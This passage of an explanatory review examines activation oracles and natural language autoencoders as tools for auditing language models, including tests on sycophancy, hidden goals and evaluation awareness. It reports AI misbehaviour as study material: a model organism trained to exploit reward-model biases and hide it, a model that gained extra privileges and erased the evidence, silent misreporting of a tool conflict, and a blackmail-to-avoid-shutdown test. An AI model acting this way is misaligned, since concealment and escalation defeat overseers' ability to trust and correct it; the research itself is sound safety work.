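Adding an adapter $A$ to the fine-tuned model $M + \delta$ lets the model describe itself. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, the same network can also be seen as a separate explainer, $M + A$, that takes the change $\delta$ as input, much as an oracle takes an activation. The researchers can therefore train one adapter on many different changes and then attach it to a model whose change they don't know. The user can ask the model what it has learned without picking a prompt, a layer or a token.

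The equation guarantees that the two networks are identical, but not that their answers are correct. An adapter trained with this method reportedly transfers poorly to behaviours unlike those in its training. A researcher who worked on the activation oracles has said informally that follow-up work generalises better, though not as well as the oracles, and attributes the improvement mainly to more varied training data.

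Varied training data is hard to produce for a weight explainer, because each new kind of change requires someone to fine-tune models with a known change of that kind. An activation oracle, by contrast, can learn from ordinary web text.

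## Tests on ordinary reasoning, with nearby text controlled

Fine-tuning a secret into a model keeps the answer out of the prompt, but it also produces an unusual model. Investigators mostly want to examine models that haven't been altered this way, for example as they solve maths problems or advise users. In those cases, the text around an activation often contains the answer or a strong hint of it, so an explainer can be right without reading anything the model computed.

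### Two ways to be right without reading the model's state

Text inversion, in which an explainer answers from recovered nearby words, can look just like a real reading of the model's state. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda give the example of a model that has been writing about modular arithmetic and is about to stop and reconsider. Asked what the model is uncertain about, an oracle might answer "modular arithmetic". It could have read the model's uncertainty or just copied two words from the previous line. Any method that reads activations has this problem, but activation oracles are especially prone to it because of how they are trained.

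A correct answer is weak evidence that an oracle reads the computation if the oracle could usually get it by recovering the text. Suppose an oracle that reads the computation would get a question right 95% of the time, and one that only recovers the text would get it right 90% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the oracle reads the computation by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and twenty correct answers in a row would only about triple them. If the oracle that only recovers the text would be right just 10% of the time, a single correct answer multiplies the odds by 9.5. The choice of questions therefore matters much more than their number.

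Text inversion also makes the oracle redundant, since anyone with the transcript could read that instead. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had already found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations gave no information that a model couldn't get from the input text.

The oracle can also answer correctly from facts it learned in training. Qwen3 models have learned facts about politically sensitive topics in China that they refuse to discuss or lie about, and Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether the target model was hiding information about three of these topics. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine checks when it received activations and in seven of nine when it received none. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript also detected it in five. Nine checks are too few to show that the activations made the oracle less accurate, but it clearly didn't need them.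 It inherited the same facts from Qwen, and its further training seems to have loosened the censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* therefore recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve.

### The same words in a different state

The most direct control keeps the words fixed and changes the information the model has. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one version that gives all the necessary information and one that leaves something out. For instance, one prompt gives a swimming pool's length and width, while its partner gives only the floor area. When Qwen3-32B worked on the incomplete version, its written reasoning was visibly confused.

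They took 54 fragments of this reasoning that don't reveal whether the problem is complete, such as "That means we only need to". They gave the oracle the activations from each fragment in three conditions and asked it whether the model was missing information.

| Condition | Problem | Words at the point examined | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | The model's own | 59% |
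| B | Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| C | Incomplete | Copied from condition A | 57% |

The oracle's apparent ability to detect some confusion when A is compared with B may come from the wording, since the model can phrase things differently when it is confused. A and C have identical words at the point examined and differ only in the earlier context. The oracle gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases. The percentages imply that in the one exception it reported missing information for the complete problem and not for the incomplete one. The oracle never named what was missing, although the post's summary lists one success in 54.

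This failure is more informative than a success would have been. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the activations in condition C could contain traces of the incomplete prompt. An oracle could have detected the gap by recovering the prompt from those traces, without reading anything about the model's confusion. Using identical words therefore rules out copying from the fragment itself, but not text inversion over a longer distance. The oracle failed to detect the gap either through text inversion or by reading the model's confusion.

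It's less clear that the oracle is to blame. The model may have been confused elsewhere in its reasoning but not have represented this at the words "That means we only need to", particularly since the experimenters inserted those words. A probe trained to separate A from C would show whether the activations differed in a usable way. The verdicts are also yes-or-no, so they wouldn't show a change in the oracle's confidence too small to change its answer.

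### Arithmetic and flattery

In the arithmetic test, the oracle had to give a number that the model had not yet written. It received activations from either the whole prompt or only the formatting markers just before the reply. It repeated the same few numbers in both conditions, even for 1 + 1. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to reading computed results, because an oracle that recovered the text "1 + 1" could have added the numbers itself. The oracle wasn't using the activations to answer this question, whatever they contained, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model had already computed its answer.

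The sycophancy test is closer to what a safety auditor would want to know. A sycophantic model changes its answer to please the user. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 moral dilemmas from Scruples, a dataset of real-life anecdotes. In each one, adding a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen3-32B's answer from A to B. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, the model then argued for B without mentioning the user. The researchers built a test set of ten prompts with the hint and ten without, and asked questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" at every fifth token of the reasoning.

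AUC (the AUROC used earlier for probes) measures how well the oracle ranked sycophantic responses above honest ones. The oracle reached 0.60 when it received activations from the model's whole reply, and showed little signal at most other positions. A linear probe reached 0.77 on the same activations. The post's summary gives the oracle's score on this test as 0.55, but its main text lists that figure for a different test, predicting whether the model would answer A or B.

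The comparison with the probe is weaker than it looks. Jakkli and colleagues scored the probe on its own training data, so 0.77 is probably too high. And the two groups of responses also differ in the answer they argue for, so a probe could separate them by detecting A or B without detecting sycophancy. The test set is a further problem. If each of the 20 prompts contributed one response, the standard error of a guesser's AUC would be

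$$\sqrt{\frac{10 + 10 + 1}{12 \cdot 10 \cdot 10}} \approx 0.13$$

A score of 0.60 is then compatible with guessing, but it doesn't rule out a moderately good oracle either.

### Why a model changes its mind

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and revise their approach, which researchers call backtracking. The reason may not appear in the text until later, if at all, so backtracking is a natural place to use an explainer. Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems and found 2,300 turning points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one, the model wrote that the final result should be −4006 and then turned to verifying its last step. The oracle received only a few activations from around the turning point and had to identify whether the model was missing information, uncertain or considering alternatives, and give the specifics.

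About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could also answer from the preceding text, which left about 100 of the 2,300, or roughly 5%. This filter can discard cases in which the oracle did read the computation but the text was also enough, and it can keep lucky guesses. The oracle did extract something, because a language model that saw only the words at the turning point answered none of 181 cases correctly. However, that model got 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt.

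To find out what the oracle had extracted, they took cases it had answered correctly and inserted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, keeping the words at the turning point the same. In the 15 edited cases, the oracle gave the right new reason eight times, repeated its old answer five times and gave a wrong new reason twice. All eight correct answers restated a word from just before the turning point.

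One of these cases shows why the result is hard to interpret. The model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original, it used an algebraic identity, and the oracle reported that it was exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, it checked the last digit and wrote that this tested only the units digit, and the oracle reported uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit". The oracle saw activations only from the full stop and the word "Wait", so the information must have come from those activations. But the model had just written down its actual reason for doubt. When a model does this immediately before acting on the reason, even a perfect reader of its computation would repeat the nearby words. The edits show that the oracle responds to context, but they can't show whether it reads the model's computation or restates nearby text.

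Vague wording made the oracle's answers even harder to score. In a separate sample of 77 probes from 33 problems, a language-model judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's responses as vague. A response such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any maths problem and is nearly impossible to refute. More specific answers were often confabulations. In one case, the model was working out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, but the oracle reported that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

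### Where the oracles beat the text

The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. Given four plausible reasons for a change of direction, it picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the words at that point. The test had only 15 questions, so this lead is about three questions. The text-only model also scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the options themselves must have contained clues to the answer.

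The oracle also predicted words in the chain of thought better than a text-only model did. Its F1 score was 0.38 for the next token and 0.45 for the previous one, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for the text-only model. F1 combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of right words that are predicted. The larger gain, on the previous token, directly measures text inversion.

The clearest success came from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to influence its output. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" vector so weakly that the model's reply hardly changed, and a language model given the reply detected nothing unusual. When the oracle was asked what the model was thinking about, its answer included the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean. Those words did not appear in the text, so text inversion can't explain the answer. But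 the experimenters had put one strong, easily named concept into every activation, which doesn't happen in ordinary reasoning.

### Whether the tests undersold the oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues replied in June 2026, in an appendix to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, that some of the poor results come from how people measure the oracles' performance. They first object to using accuracy on yes/no questions, because oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question and so are right half of the time on a balanced test. On one sycophancy task, they found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

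An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to three sycophantic responses and 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02 to three honest ones. Every probability is below one half, so the oracle answers "No" six times and is right three times. Yet the sycophantic response has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

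This is a good reason to report the AUC, but it can't fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' result, because they had already reported an AUC. They tested Qwen3-32B on their own small set of responses, while Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and built a different task, so either the model or the task could account for the gap between 0.60 and 0.83. The point applies more to the missing-information test, which did count plain verdicts.

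A high AUC is also less useful than it sounds to somebody examining a single transcript. The oracle in the example answers "No" for all three sycophantic responses. To use its probabilities, the investigator needs some labelled cases to learn that 0.10 is high for this question.

They also complain that testers often give the oracle only the last activation or two, although the reason for backtracking may be spread over dozens of tokens. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text at about 20 tokens and beat it at 50.

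The larger window also gives the oracle more text to recover, so the improvement alone doesn't show that it reads the computation better. Beating a model that has the full text is stronger evidence, but the oracle had been trained on similar questions and plain Qwen3-8B hadn't. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same questions but given the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project and found similar performance, though they don't trust that run enough to offer it as strong evidence. A clear tie would mean that the oracle adds nothing for someone who wants to monitor a model and has its transcript. The activations could still contain the information, because a copy of the target that reads the same text recomputes much the same activations internally.

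Their benchmark, AObench, includes a version of the identical-words test. It gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. In a model card on the model-hosting site FriendliAI, an oracle trained with the original recipe scores 0.756 and one trained with the recipe of Bauer and colleagues scores 0.911. These are the uploader's own figures, for a newer target model. If they hold up, oracles are more sensitive to context than the 53 identical verdicts suggest. But an oracle's answers could also differ because it recovers different earlier text from the activations.

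### A larger test with a newer oracle

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) nearly repeats the sycophancy test with both of these measurement problems fixed. The target is an unmodified Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle follows a recipe from the research organisation Transluce and reads up to 2,048 tokens of the transcript at every layer. The dilemmas again come from Scruples. The researchers call an answer sycophantic if the model gives a stable opinion when asked neutrally but adopts the user's opposite view in at least four of five attempts. They then ask whether the model's conclusion would have changed if the user had not given an opinion.

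The oracle's AUC was 0.638 on 400 responses, clearly better than guessing, so the earlier 0.60 may have reflected a weak but real signal. GLM-5.3, another language model, scored higher (0.697) just by reading the transcript, and Qwen itself scored 0.754 when asked the same question. Even with the corrections proposed by Bauer and colleagues, detecting sycophancy in an ordinary model therefore isn't easy, at least for this oracle.

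The oracle did better on some tasks. Over five kinds of misbehaviour, including lying under pressure and cheating at programming tasks, it averaged 0.796, compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3. On one type of question, it beat every method that read the text. These questions involved predicting something about the reply from the user's prompt alone, such as whether a response to "Tell me a dad joke" would open with a greeting or go straight to the set-up.

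| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 71% |
| Copy of Qwen trained to answer questions about its own behaviour | 63% |
| Qwen, asked directly | 58% |
| Qwen, reading the prompt as an outside judge | 50% |
| GLM-5.3, reading the prompt | 48% |

The oracle couldn't have copied the answer from nearby text, because the reply didn't exist yet. It might have recovered the prompt and worked out what a model like itself would do, but the trained copy of Qwen could do the same while seeing the prompt directly, and it scored eight points lower. This is the best evidence so far that an oracle can get information from an ordinary model's activations that is harder to get by reading the text.

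The question is also familiar to this oracle, because a fifth of its training consisted of predicting the target model's replies, and the test questions came from the same research project. The sycophancy question is about what would have happened under different circumstances, which is further from its training. This difference in results would be expected if the oracle reads activations well for the kinds of question it was trained on and much less well for others, though the tasks may also differ in how much relevant information the activations contain.

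### Why fine-tuned models look easier

Karvonen and colleagues found secrets in fine-tuned models using the same family of oracles that did so badly in Jakkli and colleagues' tests. The conflict depends partly on which results one compares. The near-perfect gender score came from a choice between two answers, and the oracles were usually wrong about the secret words and the invented people, as they were on ordinary reasoning. Still, identifying a fifth of the secret words is much better than recovering no missing facts in 54 attempts, and newer work shows the same pattern. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), an early Transluce oracle reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00 at recognising when fine-tuned models falsely denied their hidden goals.

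Jakkli and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models contain the kind of strong, constant direction that Minder and colleagues described. Their pirate experiment supports this, because the oracle succeeded once they added such a direction to an ordinary model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that the way a model organism is trained strongly affects how easy it is to interpret. But a constant direction can't account for every correct answer, as the results with invented people and base64 instructions showed.

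A reader of the forum post by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that injecting activations may simply steer the oracle, which is a copy of the target, towards whatever the target was processing, and that the oracle then describes the concepts this activates. The oracle would easily report a strong concept such as "moon" or "pirate", but it might miss the fact that the target lacks a figure for the width of a pool, since no single concept represents that fact. This is a guess, but it would explain why the oracles are better at naming topics than at giving reasons.

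Another possibility is that the oracle needs a clean model for comparison. In the fine-tuned tests, the oracle starts from the original model, which doesn't have the secret, so whatever fine-tuning added could stand out. With an ordinary model there is no such contrast, because the oracle starts as a copy of the same sycophantic model it has to judge. In *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues (2026) trained two oracles from model organisms that already had an unwanted behaviour, and these oracles rarely identified it. MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) notes that this is a worst case, in which the behaviour was already fully developed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a similar effect for Taboo, in which fine-tuned oracles develop blind spots for particular concepts.

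If this is right, flaws that a model picked up in its original training would be hard to audit for, because the oracle would have them from the start and there may be no clean copy to train an oracle from. This explanation can't account for the arithmetic results, however, because the oracle also missed the answers to sums, which are not a habit it shares with its target.

The oracles and their settings also differ. The secret-word, gender and base64 results came from oracles for Gemma and Llama models, with questions chosen using labelled examples. Jakkli and colleagues mostly used an oracle for Qwen3-32B, and they chose the layer by testing several. Running that oracle on Taboo models made from Qwen3-32B would show whether it can find secrets at all.

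*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* comes closest to a controlled comparison. It applied the sycophancy test to two versions of one model. One had extra training in honesty, and the other had extra training in answering questions about its own behaviour, which it did in a separate role.

| Method (AUC) | Original Qwen | Trained for honesty | Trained to report on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
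| Activation oracle | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.829 |
| GLM-5.3, reading the transcript | 0.697 | 0.785 | 0.799 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.902 |

The question and the type of behaviour are the same in every column. Honesty training made sycophancy easier to detect from the text but didn't raise the oracle's score, whereas training the model to report on itself raised it by 0.19. Neither kind of training planted a secret. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model easier for an oracle to read, and the self-report training apparently changed the activations as well as the wording. The researchers used fresh responses from each version and say they can't cleanly separate the possible causes. Still, the result means that an oracle's accuracy on one version of a model may not carry over to another, even when the question is identical.

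## Explainers trained by reconstruction instead of labels

On ordinary models, activation oracles did best when the questions resembled their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that every explainer trained on labelled answers has this weakness, because researchers can train it only where they know the correct answers.

They add that auditors often don't know what to ask. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, nobody had a reason to ask an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. If someone had asked, the oracle could have guessed "yes" from the question alone.

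The natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the labelled answer with a test that works on any activation. One model describes the activation, and a second model tries to rebuild it from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores.

### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The activation, rescaled to a fixed length, replaces one token in this prompt. The verbaliser writes a few short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total. It never sees the text that produced the activation, and it isn't given a specific question to answer.

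The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target cut off after layer $l$, where the activation came from. Its only input is the description. A learned linear map and shift then turn its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

Write $h$ for the activation, $V$ for the verbaliser, $z$ for a description it writes and $R(z)$ for the reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared error:

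$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length one first, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, discards the original length. They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. An NLA that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and one that reconstructs activations perfectly scores 1.

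The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through a choice between words. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more probable. If three descriptions give errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely.

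Training and using an NLA takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Explaining each activation then requires generating hundreds of tokens, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

### The labels that remain

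An untrained copy of the target produces nonsense when asked to describe a mid-layer activation, because it has never received one in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what comes before each cut. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to 0.6–0.8 for the NLAs of three Claude models.

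The summaries are labels, and Opus 4.5 writes them from the text without access to the activation. The researchers prompt it to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point, and they admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating Opus 4.5's guesses about another model's internal state, much like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning can correct these guesses where that improves the reconstruction, but a penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from how it wrote after the warm start.

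The labels also keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs' descriptions became garbled while their FVE rose. The reconstruction loss doesn't require a description to be in English, or even to seem related to the activation to a reader.

The method also does not remove distribution shift. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data such as web pages. The rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models, so none of it was the target's own writing, which is what auditors mostly examine. This gap is easier to close than it would be for an oracle, because reinforcement learning on a new kind of activation does not require answers to train on. For the open models, the researchers took half of the activations for reinforcement learning from chat data.

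Reconstruction also allows text inversion, since a reconstructor that receives the original words can recompute much of the activation from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find descriptions that quote the text, but point out that a description can't contain all of it because the training texts are longer than the 500 tokens available for a description.

A short quotation from the text may be enough to score well on reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for their NLA. FVEs for different models aren't strictly comparable, but a value between 0.6 and 0.8 is weak evidence that descriptions contain more than nearby words. Their ordinary NLA wasn't simply quoting, since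 the longest run of words it copied averaged only 2.8 tokens, but the average was 11.2 for a variant that received 12 consecutive activations.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. Suppose an explainer describes a state as occurring on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the second would not affect the score. A description that gave a false purpose would also score well if its wording led the reconstructor to a similar vector.

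They contrast this with an experiment on the target model itself. Claude Haiku 3.5 appeared to represent "Texas" as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced that representation with one for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment could have exposed a wrong explanation.

The argument is sound about guarantees, but it doesn't establish that NLA explanations are usually false. True statements might still help reconstruction on average, in which case longer training should reduce the number of false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad statements about the theme were more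 often right than specific details. The researchers also tested whether repetition and the effect of deleting a claim can help separate true claims from false ones.

The information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a hidden code, because paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their order or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding labels to the training. For the last 50 rounds, they had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the text and four sampled continuations of it, and rewarded accurate claims. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, an ordinary NLA attributed an announcement from a Korean language programme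 to named universities, while the NLA supervised throughout training described a "likely university setting".

These labels cover only claims about the text and what comes next. The judge is instructed neither to reward nor to penalise claims about the model's inner state. Higher accuracy on the checkable claims could therefore make the claims about inner state seem more trustworthy without any evidence that these have improved.

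Explanations can also leave things out. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation. If a computed quantity accounts for 1% of the variation, leaving it out lowers FVE by at most about 0.01, even if that quantity determines what the model does next. Some content may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which may be unable to name the phrase that triggers it even though other techniques can detect it. They report that this hasn't obstructed their audits so far, but an auditor who relied on the explanations would struggle to notice such an omission.

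### An audit without the incriminating documents

The best evidence that NLAs generalise beyond their training text comes from an audit of a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its makers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score an AI system's replies during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

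Auditing agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew these biases were a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents an NLA and some an SAE. They had trained both tools on generic text that included none of the documents about the Oxford study.

Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for reward-model bias itself. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, even on a generic prompt such as "What is your hidden goal?"

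The NLA therefore described a concept that was missing from its own training text. But both of its halves started as copies of the audited model, which had learned about the study. The activation could have encoded only chocolate, and the verbaliser could have added the connection to reward models from its own knowledge of the study. That would be the same kind of error as calling a user Irish when the target model had not inferred this.

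For this audit, the difference hardly matters, because the auditor learns what the model was taught in either case. It would matter to someone who wants to know whether the model was thinking about reward models as it wrote a particular recipe. Running the same NLA on the original Haiku 3.5 would help settle this, because if the explanations still mentioned reward-model bias, the verbaliser would be supplying it.

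Starting the explainer from the audited model seems to have helped here, whereas Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that oracles trained from a model with an unwanted behaviour rarely identified that behaviour. The two studies used different explainers and behaviours. One possible reason for the different results is that this model was trained on documents describing its flaw in words, so the explainer copied from it had those words available.

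The choice of layer mattered too. The researchers trained the NLA just below the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way up often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The researchers used that depth for their main NLAs, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to help them choose a better one.

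The rubric may also have favoured the NLA somewhat. The researchers extended an earlier rubric because they thought it gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. They tuned the new rubric on 22 reports they had graded by hand, then froze it. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

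### Case reports from production models

When the model replied in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian before any plausible clue, such as the word "vodka", appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to switch to and almost never any other foreign language.

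This led them to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such data. This strongly supports the explanations, because the data existed independently of the NLA and the search could have found nothing.

In a second case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the reply more strongly than the tool's result did.

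The explanations also mentioned deception when the model gave its answer, but not earlier. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They may be right, but the attribution graph confirmed the arithmetic and doesn't show whether the model planned to deceive, which would matter more to a safety auditor.

The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. As Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet, the explanations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended on the new rhyme about half the time.

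In another test, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model in the same way, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. They warn that the original behaviour is brittle and doesn't seem to reproduce through the public interface.

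Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show the state is causally connected to the choice. But they note that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to the edits in the same way.

The cases don't show that anyone needed an NLA to find these causes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus read descriptions of four of the behaviours, without the explanations, and could guess the cause each time. The test may be too easy, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. An investigator with only a list of guesses also wouldn't know which one to pursue first. Still, the result makes the published cases weak evidence that NLAs have a unique benefit. The cases are also selected illustrations, so they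 don't show how often an explanation misleads investigators.

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs to audit new models. Bazzani and Mossing describe two findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. With Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped researchers spot training episodes in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reply mentioned one.

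In this case, the model's removal of evidence is documented, but its motive isn't. *Would this change your answer?* notes that system cards use interpretability tools on questions without ground truth and mostly hedge the results. An investigator could test an explanation of the motive by varying the task and checking whether the model still removes the evidence when nobody could detect it.

### Whether a model suspects a test

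In their most systematic attempt to test claims about a model's inner state, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use and may not write its suspicion down. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should raise or lower it and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly.

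The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript of Opus 4.6 and generated an explanation for each token. If at least one explanation referred to a test or benchmark, they counted the model as aware of being tested in that transcript. A language model graded the explanations and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

The first manipulation compared evaluations with real use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 it never voiced suspicion. It counted as aware in 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% for conversations on claude.ai.

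For the second manipulation, the researchers built a steering vector from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. For the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rates fell or stayed the same, although several differences were within the noise.

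All three results are in the predicted direction, so it is unlikely that the explanations mention tests at random. The steering result is the least informative because it resembles the earlier experiment in which an oracle detected an injected "pirate" vector. It shows that the NLA can report a concept researchers add to the activations.

The other two manipulations change the text, which can affect much more than the model's suspicion. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. One explanation that counted as aware read "Consistent with swebench task format". The verbaliser is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may know this format too and could have recognised it even if the target had drawn no conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a single activation leaves less room for such inferences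 than a whole transcript would, but they call this speculation.

The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one explanation in 50 is enough. If the explanations were independent, 26% of transcripts would count as aware when just 0.6% of explanations mentioned a test:

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 0.26$$

The researchers accordingly recommend using the rates only to compare conditions, not as estimates of how strongly the model suspects a test.

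In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model's replies stated a suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA detected one. The sample of 50 tokens usually missed the statement because the replies were thousands of tokens long. But even when the researchers looked at tokens right next to the statement, the explanations didn't mention a test. Since the NLA can miss a suspicion even as the model writes it down, the absence of such mentions elsewhere is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

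### Tests with known answers

The clearest tests since the NLA paper share authors with it, so they aren't fully independent, but several of their results are unfavourable to NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing built tests for NLAs trained on Qwen3-8B. In one group of tests, the NLA's explanations had to reveal a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when it answered from these explanations than when it answered from the text itself. The explanations evidently contained information that Qwen3-8B couldn't report when asked.

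Part of this advantage could come from the warm start, which trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and may have taught it to mention such details. The benefit also depends on not having a model that reads the text better, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both answered from the text alone.

Another test measures whether explanations reveal why the model made a mistake. Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to tell from an explanation whether the mark was the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up, but they asked only whether the squares marked correct answers, which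 is a fact about the text.

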